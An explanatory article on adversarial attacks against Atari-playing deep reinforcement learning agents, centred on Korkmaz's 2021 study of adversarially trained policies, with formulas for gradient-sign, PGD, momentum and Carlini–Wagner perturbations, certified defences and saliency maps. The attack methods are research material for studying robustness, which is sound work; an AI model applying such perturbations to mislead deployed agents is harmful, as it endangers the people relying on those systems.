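# Ezgi Korkmaz's "Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies" and the early studies of adversarial reinforcement learning (2020–2021)

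## How small changes to the screen mislead a game-playing agent

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. At each step, the network receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. Over millions of steps, training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Researchers often test these methods on old Atari video games, which take little compute to run, keep score and give the network only the picture on the screen. By the mid-2010s, agents trained this way played many of the games better than people do. In 2017, two groups showed that the same agents lose badly when someone alters the picture by amounts too small to see. Such an alteration, computed to make the network choose a different action, is called an adversarial perturbation.

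Ezgi Korkmaz, then at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published a series of papers on the problem in 2020 and 2021. The central one, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), studies agents that had already received training meant to protect them.

### From screen to action

Most of the agents in Korkmaz's papers learn with a method called double deep Q-network (DDQN). Their input is usually the last four screen images, converted to greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and rescaled so that black is 0 and white is 1. The four images contain 28,224 pixel values in total and are enough to show which way a ball is moving.

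For each action a the game allows, the network outputs a Q-value, Q(s,a). This is its estimate of the total future reward from taking a in state s and acting well afterwards, with distant rewards counting a little less than near ones. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. This rule for choosing an action from an observation is the agent's policy.

Training pulls each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If one network both picks and values the next action, random errors push the estimates upwards, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. DDQN therefore keeps two copies of the network, one to pick the action and the other to value it.

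Suppose an agent playing Pong has three actions, and for the current screen its network outputs 2.10 for up, 2.04 for stay and 1.70 for down. The paddle goes up, but the lead over stay is only 0.06. Suppose also that near this screen the network behaves like a linear function, and that changing any one pixel from black to white raises or lowers the gap between stay and up by 0.001. No single pixel can then change the choice. But an attacker who knows the direction for every pixel can brighten those where brightening favours stay and darken the rest, each by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Across all 28,224 pixels, the shifts add up to 28,224 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.11. The new values might be 2.05 for up, 2.10 for stay and 1.71 for down, so the paddle stops.

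Random changes of the same size mostly cancel each other out. Their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 168 in this example, so the typical shift is about 0.0007.

### The gradient sign methods and the first attacks

Real networks are not linear, though they often come close to it over surprisingly large regions, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, point out. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had devised for image classifiers, relies on this:

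x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, and y is the output that the attacker wants to move the network away from. J is a loss that rises as the output departs from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which J rises as each pixel brightens. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel in that direction by ε, the perturbation bound.

Huang and colleagues used the agent's own top-ranked action as y, because a game agent has no correct label as a classifier does. They also had to turn the Q-values into probabilities while computing the attack, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

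One big step relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the starting image. The iterated form takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_adv(N+1) = clip_ε( x_adv(N) + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_adv(N), y)) )

The search starts from the clean image, and the clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original brightness. Much of the literature calls this method projected gradient descent, or PGD.

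Huang and colleagues applied the one-step method to Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They tested agents trained with the deep Q-network (DQN), the predecessor of DDQN, and with TRPO and A3C, which learn action probabilities directly. In many cases ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the score by half or more. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on one agent also lowered the scores of others trained for the same game, even with a different algorithm, though by less.

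A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears when the image is converted back to that format. The attacker in this experiment therefore has to change the numbers that enter the network, because tampering with the display would not be enough. The result is better read as a measurement of the network's sensitivity than as a practical way to cheat at Pong.

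Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, worked at the same time on a narrower case, an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, and it took about 0.05 to ruin the agent's play. The gradient sign method succeeded at far lower levels. They also tried perturbing only some of the frames. Perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, was not very effective. Perturbing only when the agent's estimate of its future reward passed a threshold worked much better with about 120 frames per episode, which shows that the timing of an attack matters.

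### Two ways to strengthen the attack

Changing an agent's action does not necessarily hurt its performance. Korkmaz (2022) notes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* that no one can look up the correct action for a state, and that the only objective measure of an agent is the reward it ends up with. In the Pong example, switching from up to stay lowers the network's value estimate by only 0.06, so the attacker gains little. An attacker can therefore improve both the search for the perturbation and the choice of target. Korkmaz's first two contributions each addressed one of these.

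The first was a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Korkmaz's *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain* (2020). Momentum means that each step of the iterated search keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. In Nesterov's version the attacker first looks ahead to where the old direction leads and takes the gradient there. Korkmaz restated the update in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021) and again in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

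v(t+1) = μ · v(t) + g / ‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of J at the point s_adv(t) + μ · v(t)

s_adv(t+1) = s_adv(t) + α · v(t+1) / ‖v(t+1)‖₂

The vector v is the running direction, and μ is the fraction of it kept at each step. For example, an image might have two pixels, with v = (0.6, −0.4) and μ = 0.5.

1. The look-ahead point lies (0.3, −0.2) away from the current image.
2. Say the gradient there is (3, 1). Dividing by the sum of its absolute entries, 4, gives (0.75, 0.25).
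3. Adding the surviving half of the old direction gives a new one of (1.05, 0.05).
4. Scaled to length 1 this is roughly (1.00, 0.05), and the image moves by α along it.

The second pixel had been getting darker. The gradient at the look-ahead point points towards brightening it, so the darkening stops almost at once. Ordinary momentum would have used the gradient at the current image and might have stopped the darkening a step later.

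Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022) built attacks with ordinary momentum in *ACADIA*. They give the usual reasons for using it, that it helps the search escape poor local maxima and steadies its direction. They found that momentum helped mostly in harder settings, such as forcing one particular action. How much the look-ahead adds is less clear. In the 2024 experiments Korkmaz set μ to 0.1, so a gradient from two steps back has a hundredth of the weight of the current one, which makes the method fairly close to plain iteration.

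The second contribution, *Bounded Myopic Adversaries*, which Korkmaz wrote with Sandberg and Dán, gives the attacker a different goal. The attacker looks for the bounded perturbation that minimises Q(s, a′), the value in the true state s of the action a′ that the agent picks on seeing the altered state. In the Pong example, this attacker would try to make the agent choose down, which lowers the value by 0.40, if the bound allows it. Pattanaik and colleagues used a related objective in 2018, which raises the probability of the worst action. Korkmaz, Sandberg and Dán claim that their formulation does significant damage with perturbations "several orders of magnitude" smaller than earlier attacks needed.

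The label "myopic" is fair because the attacker judges each frame alone. A Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act well from the next step on, which is false if the attack continues. A stronger attacker might allow a harmless move because it leads to a position where the next perturbation is fatal. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), the attacker tries to minimize the agent's total expected reward. It first works out which changes of action would reduce this reward most over the whole game, then searches for the pixel changes that produce them. A myopic attack can prove that an agent is weak, but an agent that survives one may still fail against an attacker who plans ahead.

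### Training an agent to withstand the changes

The obvious defence, called adversarial training, is to perturb the screen during training as well so that the agent learns to cope. Kos and Song tried this in 2017, and their retrained Pong agent resisted the gradient sign method, even at strengths not used in training. They warned that it might still be vulnerable to slower, optimisation-based attacks. These include the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that alters the output. They also mapped which action the agent chose as they changed a single frame along two directions, and the map looked more fragmented after retraining.

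Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) later ran harsher tests in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacking agents that had seen perturbations in half of their training frames. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, those agents did no better than agents with no defence.

Zhang and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in an environment, which has states, actions, rewards and rules for moving from state to state. Their state-adversarial version adds an adversary, who shows the agent a state ŝ from a permitted set B(s) in place of the true state s. The environment still moves on from s. In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every image that differs from the real one by at most 1/255 at each pixel.

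Playing well and being hard to mislead are different goals, as a toy world of three states shows. An agent that always acts correctly in this world collects a discounted total reward of 100. If an adversary can disguise any state as any other, it can make this agent act wrongly every time, and the total drops to 0. An agent that flips a coin in every state ignores what it sees, so it collects 50 with or without the adversary. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in some state-adversarial problems, no single policy is best in every state.

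They also prove that the loss an optimal adversary can cause is at most a constant times the largest change it can make to the agent's action probabilities. The bound is almost useless as a numerical estimate. With a discount of 0.99, the constant is almost 20,000 times the largest single reward, while the total discounted reward can never exceed 100 times that reward. The bound is useful for identifying what training should hold steady, which is the action probabilities. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value either changes its action completely or not at all, so training should keep its top-ranked action from changing.

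State-adversarial DDQN, or SA-DDQN, does this with a penalty added to the usual training loss:

R = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action the network prefers on the clean image, and c is a small positive constant. For each training image, the procedure finds the permitted alteration that makes a rival action score highest relative to a*. In the Pong example, "stay" reaches 2.10 and "up" 2.05, so the penalty is 0.05. Training reduces the penalty until "up" leads by at least c under every permitted alteration, after which the penalty has no further effect.

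Finding the worst alteration exactly takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues offer two alternatives. One is a PGD search, which may miss the worst case. The other, convex relaxation, replaces the network's non-linear units with simple bounds, so that one calculation gives an upper limit on the penalty across all permitted images. Training then lowers that limit.

Under attack, their undefended agents' scores fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The table compares the older form of adversarial training, in which half the frames were perturbed, with SA-DDQN using convex relaxation. Each pair of scores gives the mean first without an attack, then under ten-step PGD.

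| Game | Half the frames perturbed | SA-DDQN | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 → 0.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

The last column gives the share of the agent's moves that carry a certificate. A certificate proves that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel to a given frame, by any method, will alter the agent's action. It doesn't cover larger changes. A frame without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the outer limits may be too loose to tell. In Pong, every frame in the test games had a certificate, so the score in those games was safe too, but Zhang and colleagues consider a guaranteed score impossible for most tasks. The version trained with PGD search kept much of its score under attack but had no certified actions. How much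 of SA-DDQN's play is certified at 1/255 therefore depends on the game and the training variant, and in RoadRunner more than half the moves had no certificate.

This was a large advance in protection against the attacks of the day. But the penalty constrains only the top action, and only against small pixel-wise changes. Training can alter everything else about the agent, and the Freeway scores in undisturbed play suggest that it does, since the certified agent scored 30 and the undefended one 34. In 2021 Korkmaz asked whether adversarial training might shift the agent's sensitivity, removing its dependence on some non-robust features and creating a dependence on others. Non-robust features are patterns in the input that help the network do its task but that a change too small for people to notice can alter.

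## What kind of image change still fools a defended agent

Korkmaz presented *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in July 2021. The paper examines how adversarially trained agents differ in sensitivity from ordinarily trained ones, whether adversarial training shifts the sensitivity towards other patterns of pixel changes, and whether it creates new non-robust features while removing old ones.

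In the first experiment, Korkmaz searched for the smallest change to the screen that alters an agent's action, then measured how coarse or fine that change is. The experiment compared ordinarily trained DDQN agents with SA-DDQN agents, which are penalised during training if a change of up to 1/255 per pixel would alter their top action. Each trained agent played 10 episodes. The results cover the Atari games RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway.

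### The smallest change that alters an action

The gradient sign methods start with a fixed allowance per pixel and use up most of it. The Carlini–Wagner method, which Carlini and Wagner devised for image classifiers in 2017, looks for the smallest change that works. For a game-playing agent, Korkmaz states the problem like this:

minimise ‖s_adv − s‖ₚ over all s_adv in D(s)

subject to argmaxₐ Q(s_adv, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

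Here s is the true screen and s_adv is the altered one. The size of the change is ‖s_adv − s‖ₚ, which is the ordinary Euclidean length when p = 2 and the largest change to any single pixel when p = ∞. D(s) is the set of screens within a permitted distance of s. The second line requires the action with the highest Q-value on s_adv to differ from the one on s, but it can be any other action. Korkmaz also required every pixel to change by less than 1/255.

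In the earlier Pong example, changing every pixel by 1/255 shifted the gap between "up" and "stay" by 0.11, but a shift of 0.06 was enough to close it. A change of about 0.0021 per pixel, just over half a brightness step, produces that shift, so a search for the smallest change would stop there.

Korkmaz chose this method because Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that it could break several proposed defences. It also looks for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that alters the network's decision. Where the network is close to linear, this change is largest at the pixels that affect the decision most, so it shows what the network is sensitive to better than a gradient sign attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount.

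### Broad shading and fine speckle

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. It is low for a screen that gets gradually darker from left to right and high for one covered in fine speckle, which varies from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform splits any image into waves of different frequencies. On a screen 84 pixels wide, these range from zero cycles, where every pixel's brightness changes equally, to 42 cycles, where neighbouring pixels alternate between lighter and darker.

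Each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, u and v. Korkmaz groups the waves by the larger of the two and adds up their energy, a measure the author later wrote out in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023):

E(f) = Σ |F(u,v)|², summed over all u and v with max{u,v} = f

F(u,v) is the strength of one wave in the perturbation. A wave with two cycles down the screen and five across it counts towards E(5). There are more waves at higher values of f, so even random noise gives a rising curve. The useful comparison is therefore between the two agents' curves.

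In all three games, the perturbations that fooled SA-DDQN had their energy at lower frequencies than those that fooled DDQN. Korkmaz shows this with pictures of individual perturbations and curves of E(f) averaged over many of them. The direction of the shift is clear, but its size and reliability are unclear because the paper gives no summary number, no significance test and no spread between separately trained agents.

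Korkmaz also presented the comparison in workshops at three machine-learning conferences: as *Adversarially Trained Neural Policies in Fourier Domain* at ICLR in 2021, as *Adversarially Trained Neural Policies in the Fourier Domain* at ICML, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in the Frequency Domain* at NeurIPS in 2022. The ICML and NeurIPS abstracts describe the same finding in almost the same words, so they add no independent evidence.

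The meaning of the shift is less certain. "Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies" states in its abstract that the shift indicates a higher sensitivity to low-frequency changes, but concludes in the body only that defended agents "may be more sensitive" to them. The more cautious wording is right, because the smallest change that fools an agent can become coarser without the agent becoming weaker against coarse changes. Suppose an ordinary agent changes its action under a coarse change of size at least 1 or a fine change of size at least 0.2, and adversarial training raises these thresholds to 2 and 5. The smallest change that fools the agent is now coarse instead of fine, yet the agent withstands larger changes of both kinds than before.

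The experiment also counts any change of action as a success, even a harmless one, so the curves don't show how many points the agent loses from these changes.

### The dispute over the certificate

Korkmaz also reports that the certified defence "can be overcome" by the Carlini–Wagner method within the defence's own bound of 1/255. A valid certificate rules out every method of attack within that bound, so the successful perturbations must all be on frames without a certificate.

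The number of such frames depends on the game and on whether SA-DDQN training used convex relaxation or a PGD search. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of certified actions for both methods, and *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) reports the shares for agents newly trained with their code.

| Game | Convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues | Convex relaxation, 2024 agents | PGD search, Zhang and colleagues | PGD search, 2024 agents |
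|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 81.9% | 0% | 0% |

In RoadRunner, about half the frames had no certificate in the original experiment, so the results don't conflict with Korkmaz's claim. In BankHeist, an attack on the convex version could succeed in at most about one frame in 60, which is compatible with the claim but would make successful perturbations rare.

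The Freeway result is hard to interpret because Korkmaz's paper doesn't specify which version of SA-DDQN the experiments used. The paper describes SA-DDQN as certified, which suggests the convex version. But if Korkmaz attacked a convex version like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, the attack should have found nothing, yet the paper includes Freeway perturbations for the defended agent. An attack on the PGD version would be consistent with this, since Zhang and colleagues cut that version's Freeway score from 33.9 to 23.7 with a ten-step attack at 1/255.

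There are other possible explanations. A certificate applies to one trained network, and a second network trained by the same method may have fewer certificates. The RoadRunner shares of 47.5% and 81.9% show how much this can vary. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that the agents Zhang and colleagues released see one frame at a time instead of four and choose among at most six actions, which makes robust training easier. An SA-DDQN agent trained on the standard version of the games might have fewer certificates. If the two studies scaled pixel values differently, a change that looks smaller than 1/255 could actually be larger.

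*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also tested the released convex agents with five attacks, including Korkmaz's momentum method from 2020. In BankHeist, the average score without an attack was 1,237, and no attack brought it below 1,233. In RoadRunner, the strongest attack lowered the average from 46,440 to 38,652. RoadRunner scores varied widely between episodes, so that drop is only a rough estimate, but the difference between the two games fits their certified shares. None of the five attacks was the Carlini–Wagner method, but this makes no difference for certified frames.

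The most likely explanation is that Korkmaz's perturbations came from frames, or from whole networks, without certificates. In that case, the paper shows that SA-DDQN training doesn't protect every decision at 1/255, as Zhang and colleagues' figures had already implied, but it doesn't show that the certificates failed. Settling the Freeway case would require computing the certificates for Korkmaz's own network on the frames where the attack succeeded.

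The answer also affects the Fourier result. An ordinary agent has a small effective perturbation in most frames. A convex SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist has one in at most 1.6% of them, and those may be unusual moments in the game. If so, the two curves would come from different game situations as well as different agents. This problem would probably be much smaller with the PGD version.

### Tests at chosen frequencies

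In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test on image classifiers. They added one wave of a chosen frequency at a time to small photographs, always with the same total strength, and recorded how often each classifier made a mistake. The ordinarily trained classifier did badly at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one did much better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

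Yin and colleagues also found the shift that Korkmaz later reported for game-playing agents. PGD perturbations against the adversarially trained classifier had more of their energy at low frequencies. For classifiers, then, coarser perturbations do indicate a real weakness to coarse changes, at least at the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shapes because photographs hold most of their content at low frequencies. Atari agents may be less able to ignore fine detail, since a ball in Pong covers only a few pixels.

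Their study also gives two reasons for caution. The frequencies in a perturbation depend partly on how the attack builds it, so a different attack could give a different spectrum. Frequency alone also does not predict which changes do harm. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

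For game-playing agents, Korkmaz ran a more direct test in the 2023 paper by changing the brightness and contrast of the screen and measuring the lost score. A brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, which is a change at the lowest frequency, zero. Shifts between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent's score collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent. This is the best evidence for the 2021 suggestion. If these values are on the usual 256-level scale, as seems likely from their size, even the smallest shift is about three times what SA-DDQN trains against, so the result doesn't contradict any certificate.

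In the same paper, Korkmaz also applied a fixed set of image changes, at strengths that badly hurt the ordinary agent's performance, and the results were less clear-cut. The table shows the share of the possible score loss that each change caused.

| Change to the screen | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
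| Blur | 0.3% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Compression artefacts | 96% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

Blur removes fine detail, so an agent that relies on coarse patterns should cope with it well. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN did, and far better than the ordinary agent. But compression artefacts also come from a loss of fine detail, and they ruined both agents' play. The brightness and contrast setting hurt SA-DDQN slightly less than the ordinary agent in BankHeist, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2021 paper. RADIAL, a second form of adversarial training that Korkmaz tested, lost 98.5% under the same blur in BankHeist, so adversarial training does not always make an agent tolerate blur. Some of these agents are vulnerable to low-frequency changes, but this depends on the game, the defence and the exact change.

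Newer defences may remove some of these changes before the agent acts. They use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into realistic pictures, to reconstruct the true screen from an altered one. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit Korkmaz with the only earlier study to recognise the limits of tiny pixel-wise attacks in reinforcement learning. But they found that the simple image changes in the 2023 paper either disappear in the reconstruction or are visible to people.

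Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic screen with different content. In a driving simulator, for example, it removes the pedestrians from a crossing. A PGD attack with a bound of 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians in place. SHIFT reduced the agents' rewards by more than half in various environments, even against the diffusion-based defences.

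## Which pixels the agent depends on

The Fourier curves show how coarse or fine a successful perturbation is, but not which parts of the screen the agent depends on. To find those, Korkmaz blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how the agent's choice changed. The UAI paper presents the results as two maps, KMAP and HMAP. Korkmaz's 2021 workshop paper *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML and NeurIPS, also introduces two mapping algorithms. In both papers, Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some non-robust features and creates new ones.

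### Blacking out one pixel

KMAP gives the pixel at position (i, j) this score:

K(i,j) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′)

Here a* is the agent's preferred action on the true screen s, and a′ is its preferred action after that pixel turns black. Both Q-values come from the true screen.

Suppose the agent has three actions with Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4. Blacking out one pixel changes them to 1.7, 1.8 and 0.4, so the agent switches to the second action. On the unaltered screen that action is worth 1.5, so the pixel scores 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Blacking out another pixel gives 1.6, 1.5 and 0.4. The agent still takes the first action, so this pixel scores 0, although the first action's lead over the second has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. KMAP therefore counts only pixels that can change a decision on their own. It repeats this for every pixel and adds up the scores over the screens it receives.

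HMAP compares action probabilities instead. A softmax function turns the Q-values into probabilities π, and the score is the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after the change:

H(i,j) = −Σₐ π(s,a) · log π(s′,a), where s′ is the screen with the pixel blacked out

In the example, with the softmax temperature set to 1, the three actions start with probabilities of 55%, 34% and 11%. Turning the first pixel black changes them to 42%, 46% and 11%, which gives the pixel a score of 0.98. But a pixel with no effect scores 0.94, because the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself is zero only if one action has all the probability. The pixel that changes the decision scores only 4% more than one that does nothing. Subtracting 0.94 from each score would fix this and give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

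Maps like this, which show how much each part of an image affects a network's output, are called saliency maps. Researchers had been making them for Atari agents for several years. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred a small patch of the screen and scored it by half the squared change in the network's outputs. Any blur that changes the outputs scores above 0, even if the agent's action stays the same. KMAP adds an estimate of how much worse the changed decision is, which is useful because some changes of action are harmless.

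Greydanus and colleagues chose blur because painting over part of an image with a constant colour adds information as well as removing it. A grey square might make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. A black pixel on a lighter background likewise creates an edge. KMAP also can't measure the importance of a pixel that is already black, since blacking it out changes nothing and the score is always 0. If the agent's choice of action depends on a black patch being empty, the map won't show it.

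Blacking out a pixel is also a large change. A mid-grey pixel drops by about 128 brightness steps, while SA-DDQN trains against changes of one step. A high KMAP score therefore shows that the agent depends on a pixel, but not that a change too small to notice would mislead it. The usual definition of a non-robust feature requires that such a small change can mislead the agent.

### The heatmaps

In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent's KMAP is brightest along several rows in a part of the screen that the agent can't enter. The defended agent's map is brightest along a column elsewhere. Korkmaz finds it striking that an agent is sensitive to an area it never visits.

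Such an area can still carry information. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, and they suspected that the agent used it to track its place in a memorised route. When they changed the displayed number, for instance by resetting it to zero every few steps, the agent earned less reward, typically because it died early. The bright rows in RoadRunner may also contain something the agent uses. One way to test this would be to alter them during play.

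In BankHeist, each agent depends on a small block of pixels that Korkmaz identifies as the fuel gauge. The gauge is useful because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out, and adversarial training seems to have left this dependence in place. But the two blocks don't overlap. The ordinary agent's block covers positions 3–7 by 23–25, and the defended agent's covers 6–10 by 29–31. The agents may depend on different parts of the gauge, or the two training programs may crop the screen differently. If the programs do prepare the screen differently, that could explain some of the other differences between the maps, rather than adversarial training.

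The maps differ most in Freeway. The ordinary agent's map is bright where the agent plays, while the defended agent's map shows a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises from this that adversarial training "decouples" an agent's vulnerability from the features that matter for good play.

A grid could also come from the structure of the network. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, the first layer processes the screen in windows of 8 by 8 pixels, placed 4 pixels apart. The weights that apply to a pixel therefore depend on its position relative to the windows, in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates the effect on a uniform image, where windows placed 2 pixels apart produce a checkerboard in the gradient.

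This would not explain why only the defended agent shows a grid. Perhaps the ordinary agent has one too, but its strong response to the cars and the chicken hides it. If the grid repeats every 4 or 8 pixels, that would suggest that the network's layers cause it. The second layer's windows are 2 steps apart, which gives a pattern of 8 pixels on the screen. In that case the agent's sensitivity to those pixels would still be real, but it would be a poor example of a feature that adversarial training had created.

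### How concentrated the sensitivity is

Korkmaz also measures how concentrated each map is, by dividing the sum of the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares:

S(K) = ‖K‖₁ / ‖K‖₂

If k pixels have equal scores and all others score 0, this gives k/√k, or √k. Squaring a published score therefore gives an effective number of pixels. Korkmaz does not do this conversion, but it makes the results easier to picture. An 84 by 84 screen has 7,056 pixels, so the highest possible score is 84.

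| Game | Score, ordinary | Score, defended | Effective pixels, ordinary | Effective pixels, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

In all four games, the defended agent's sensitivity is far more concentrated than the undefended agent's. In Pong, the spread falls from the equivalent of about a third of the screen to four pixels. This is the clearest result from the maps, though it doesn't show which agent is more sensitive overall, because S is 2 whether four pixels score 0.5 each or 0.005 each. The sum of the scores would help show that, but the paper doesn't report it.

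SA-DDQN's training penalty would produce much of this concentration by itself. A pixel's effect here means the change in the gap between two actions' values when that pixel goes from black to white. In a nearly linear network, if shifting every pixel by 1/255 in the worst direction can't close the gap, then the gap is larger than 1/255 of the sum of the effects' absolute values. Blacking out one pixel can close the gap only if that pixel accounts for more than 1/255 of this sum. The average pixel accounts for 1/7,056, so a pixel would need about 28 times the average effect to close the gap. Few pixels will have that much, and KMAP gives all the others a score of 0.

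Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of weak features towards zero in single-layer networks. At each training step, the worst-case perturbation reduces every feature's average association with the correct answer by the perturbation bound. With a bound of 0.1, a feature with an association of 0.03 does more harm than good, so training reduces its weight. A feature with an association of 0.4 remains useful. In experiments on deeper networks, adversarial training also made saliency maps much sparser, with little or no loss of accuracy.

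These results make it plausible that SA-DDQN removes many weak sensitivities, as Korkmaz says. But a map can become sparser just because most of its bright pixels go dark, so the sparsity scores are not evidence of new sensitivities.

HMAP's sparsity scores are of little use. All eight lie between 83.9 and 84.0, just below the maximum, because even a pixel that has no effect gets a substantial score. Korkmaz correctly notes that a shift in probabilities need not change the agent's decision, and concludes from this that KMAP is the better measure, but the missing subtraction is enough to explain why the sparsity scores are nearly identical.

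The second measure of concentration is entropy. Korkmaz applies a softmax to the whole map, so that the pixels' weights add up to 1, and calculates how evenly the weight is spread. The entropy is 0 if one pixel has all the weight and ln 7,056, or about 8.86, if every pixel has equal weight.

| Game | KMAP, ordinary | KMAP, defended | HMAP, ordinary | HMAP, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 8.83 | 0.08 | 8.86 | 0.57 |
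| BankHeist | 0.0055 | about 0 | 8.86 | 0.54 |
| RoadRunner | 1.23 | 0.70 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Pong | 8.86 | 8.57 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

KMAP's entropy is lower for the defended agent in every game, which agrees with the sparsity scores. HMAP's entropy clearly separates the agents only in Freeway and BankHeist. Entropy can separate them where HMAP's sparsity can't, because adding the same amount to every pixel's score doesn't change the softmax.

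The sizes of the entropy values conflict with the sparsity scores. For the ordinary BankHeist agent, an entropy of 0.0055 means that practically all the weight is on one pixel, while the sparsity score implies about 1,475 pixels. For the defended Pong agent, the entropy instead gives the higher count, equivalent to about 5,200 equally weighted pixels, while the sparsity score is equivalent to four.

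The softmax causes this because it depends on the absolute size of the scores. If one pixel scores 1 and the rest score 0, the entropy is about 8.86, nearly the same as for a completely even map. If that pixel scores 20 instead, the entropy drops almost to 0. The sparsity score is correctly 1 in both cases. Games with large Q-values and maps that add up scores over more screens will therefore tend to have low entropy, so the sparsity scores are more reliable.

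### Whether training creates new sensitivities

The evidence for new sensitivities comes from the heatmaps. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the defended agent's map has bright pixels where the ordinary agent's map has nothing comparable. This supports a limited version of the claim, that the defended agents in these two games change their actions when certain pixels turn black, and the ordinary agents when different ones do. Korkmaz stated the conclusion more strongly in a short 2024 overview, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reprints a pair of heatmaps and says that robust training "learns a new set of non-robust features", without mentioning how large the pixel changes were.

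Researchers have often read too much into saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They tested the popular idea that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The tunnel was highly salient in the original picture, but much of that salience disappeared when they mirrored the wall of bricks, even if they mirrored the ball and paddle too. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should have responded to both the original tunnel and the mirrored one. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game itself.

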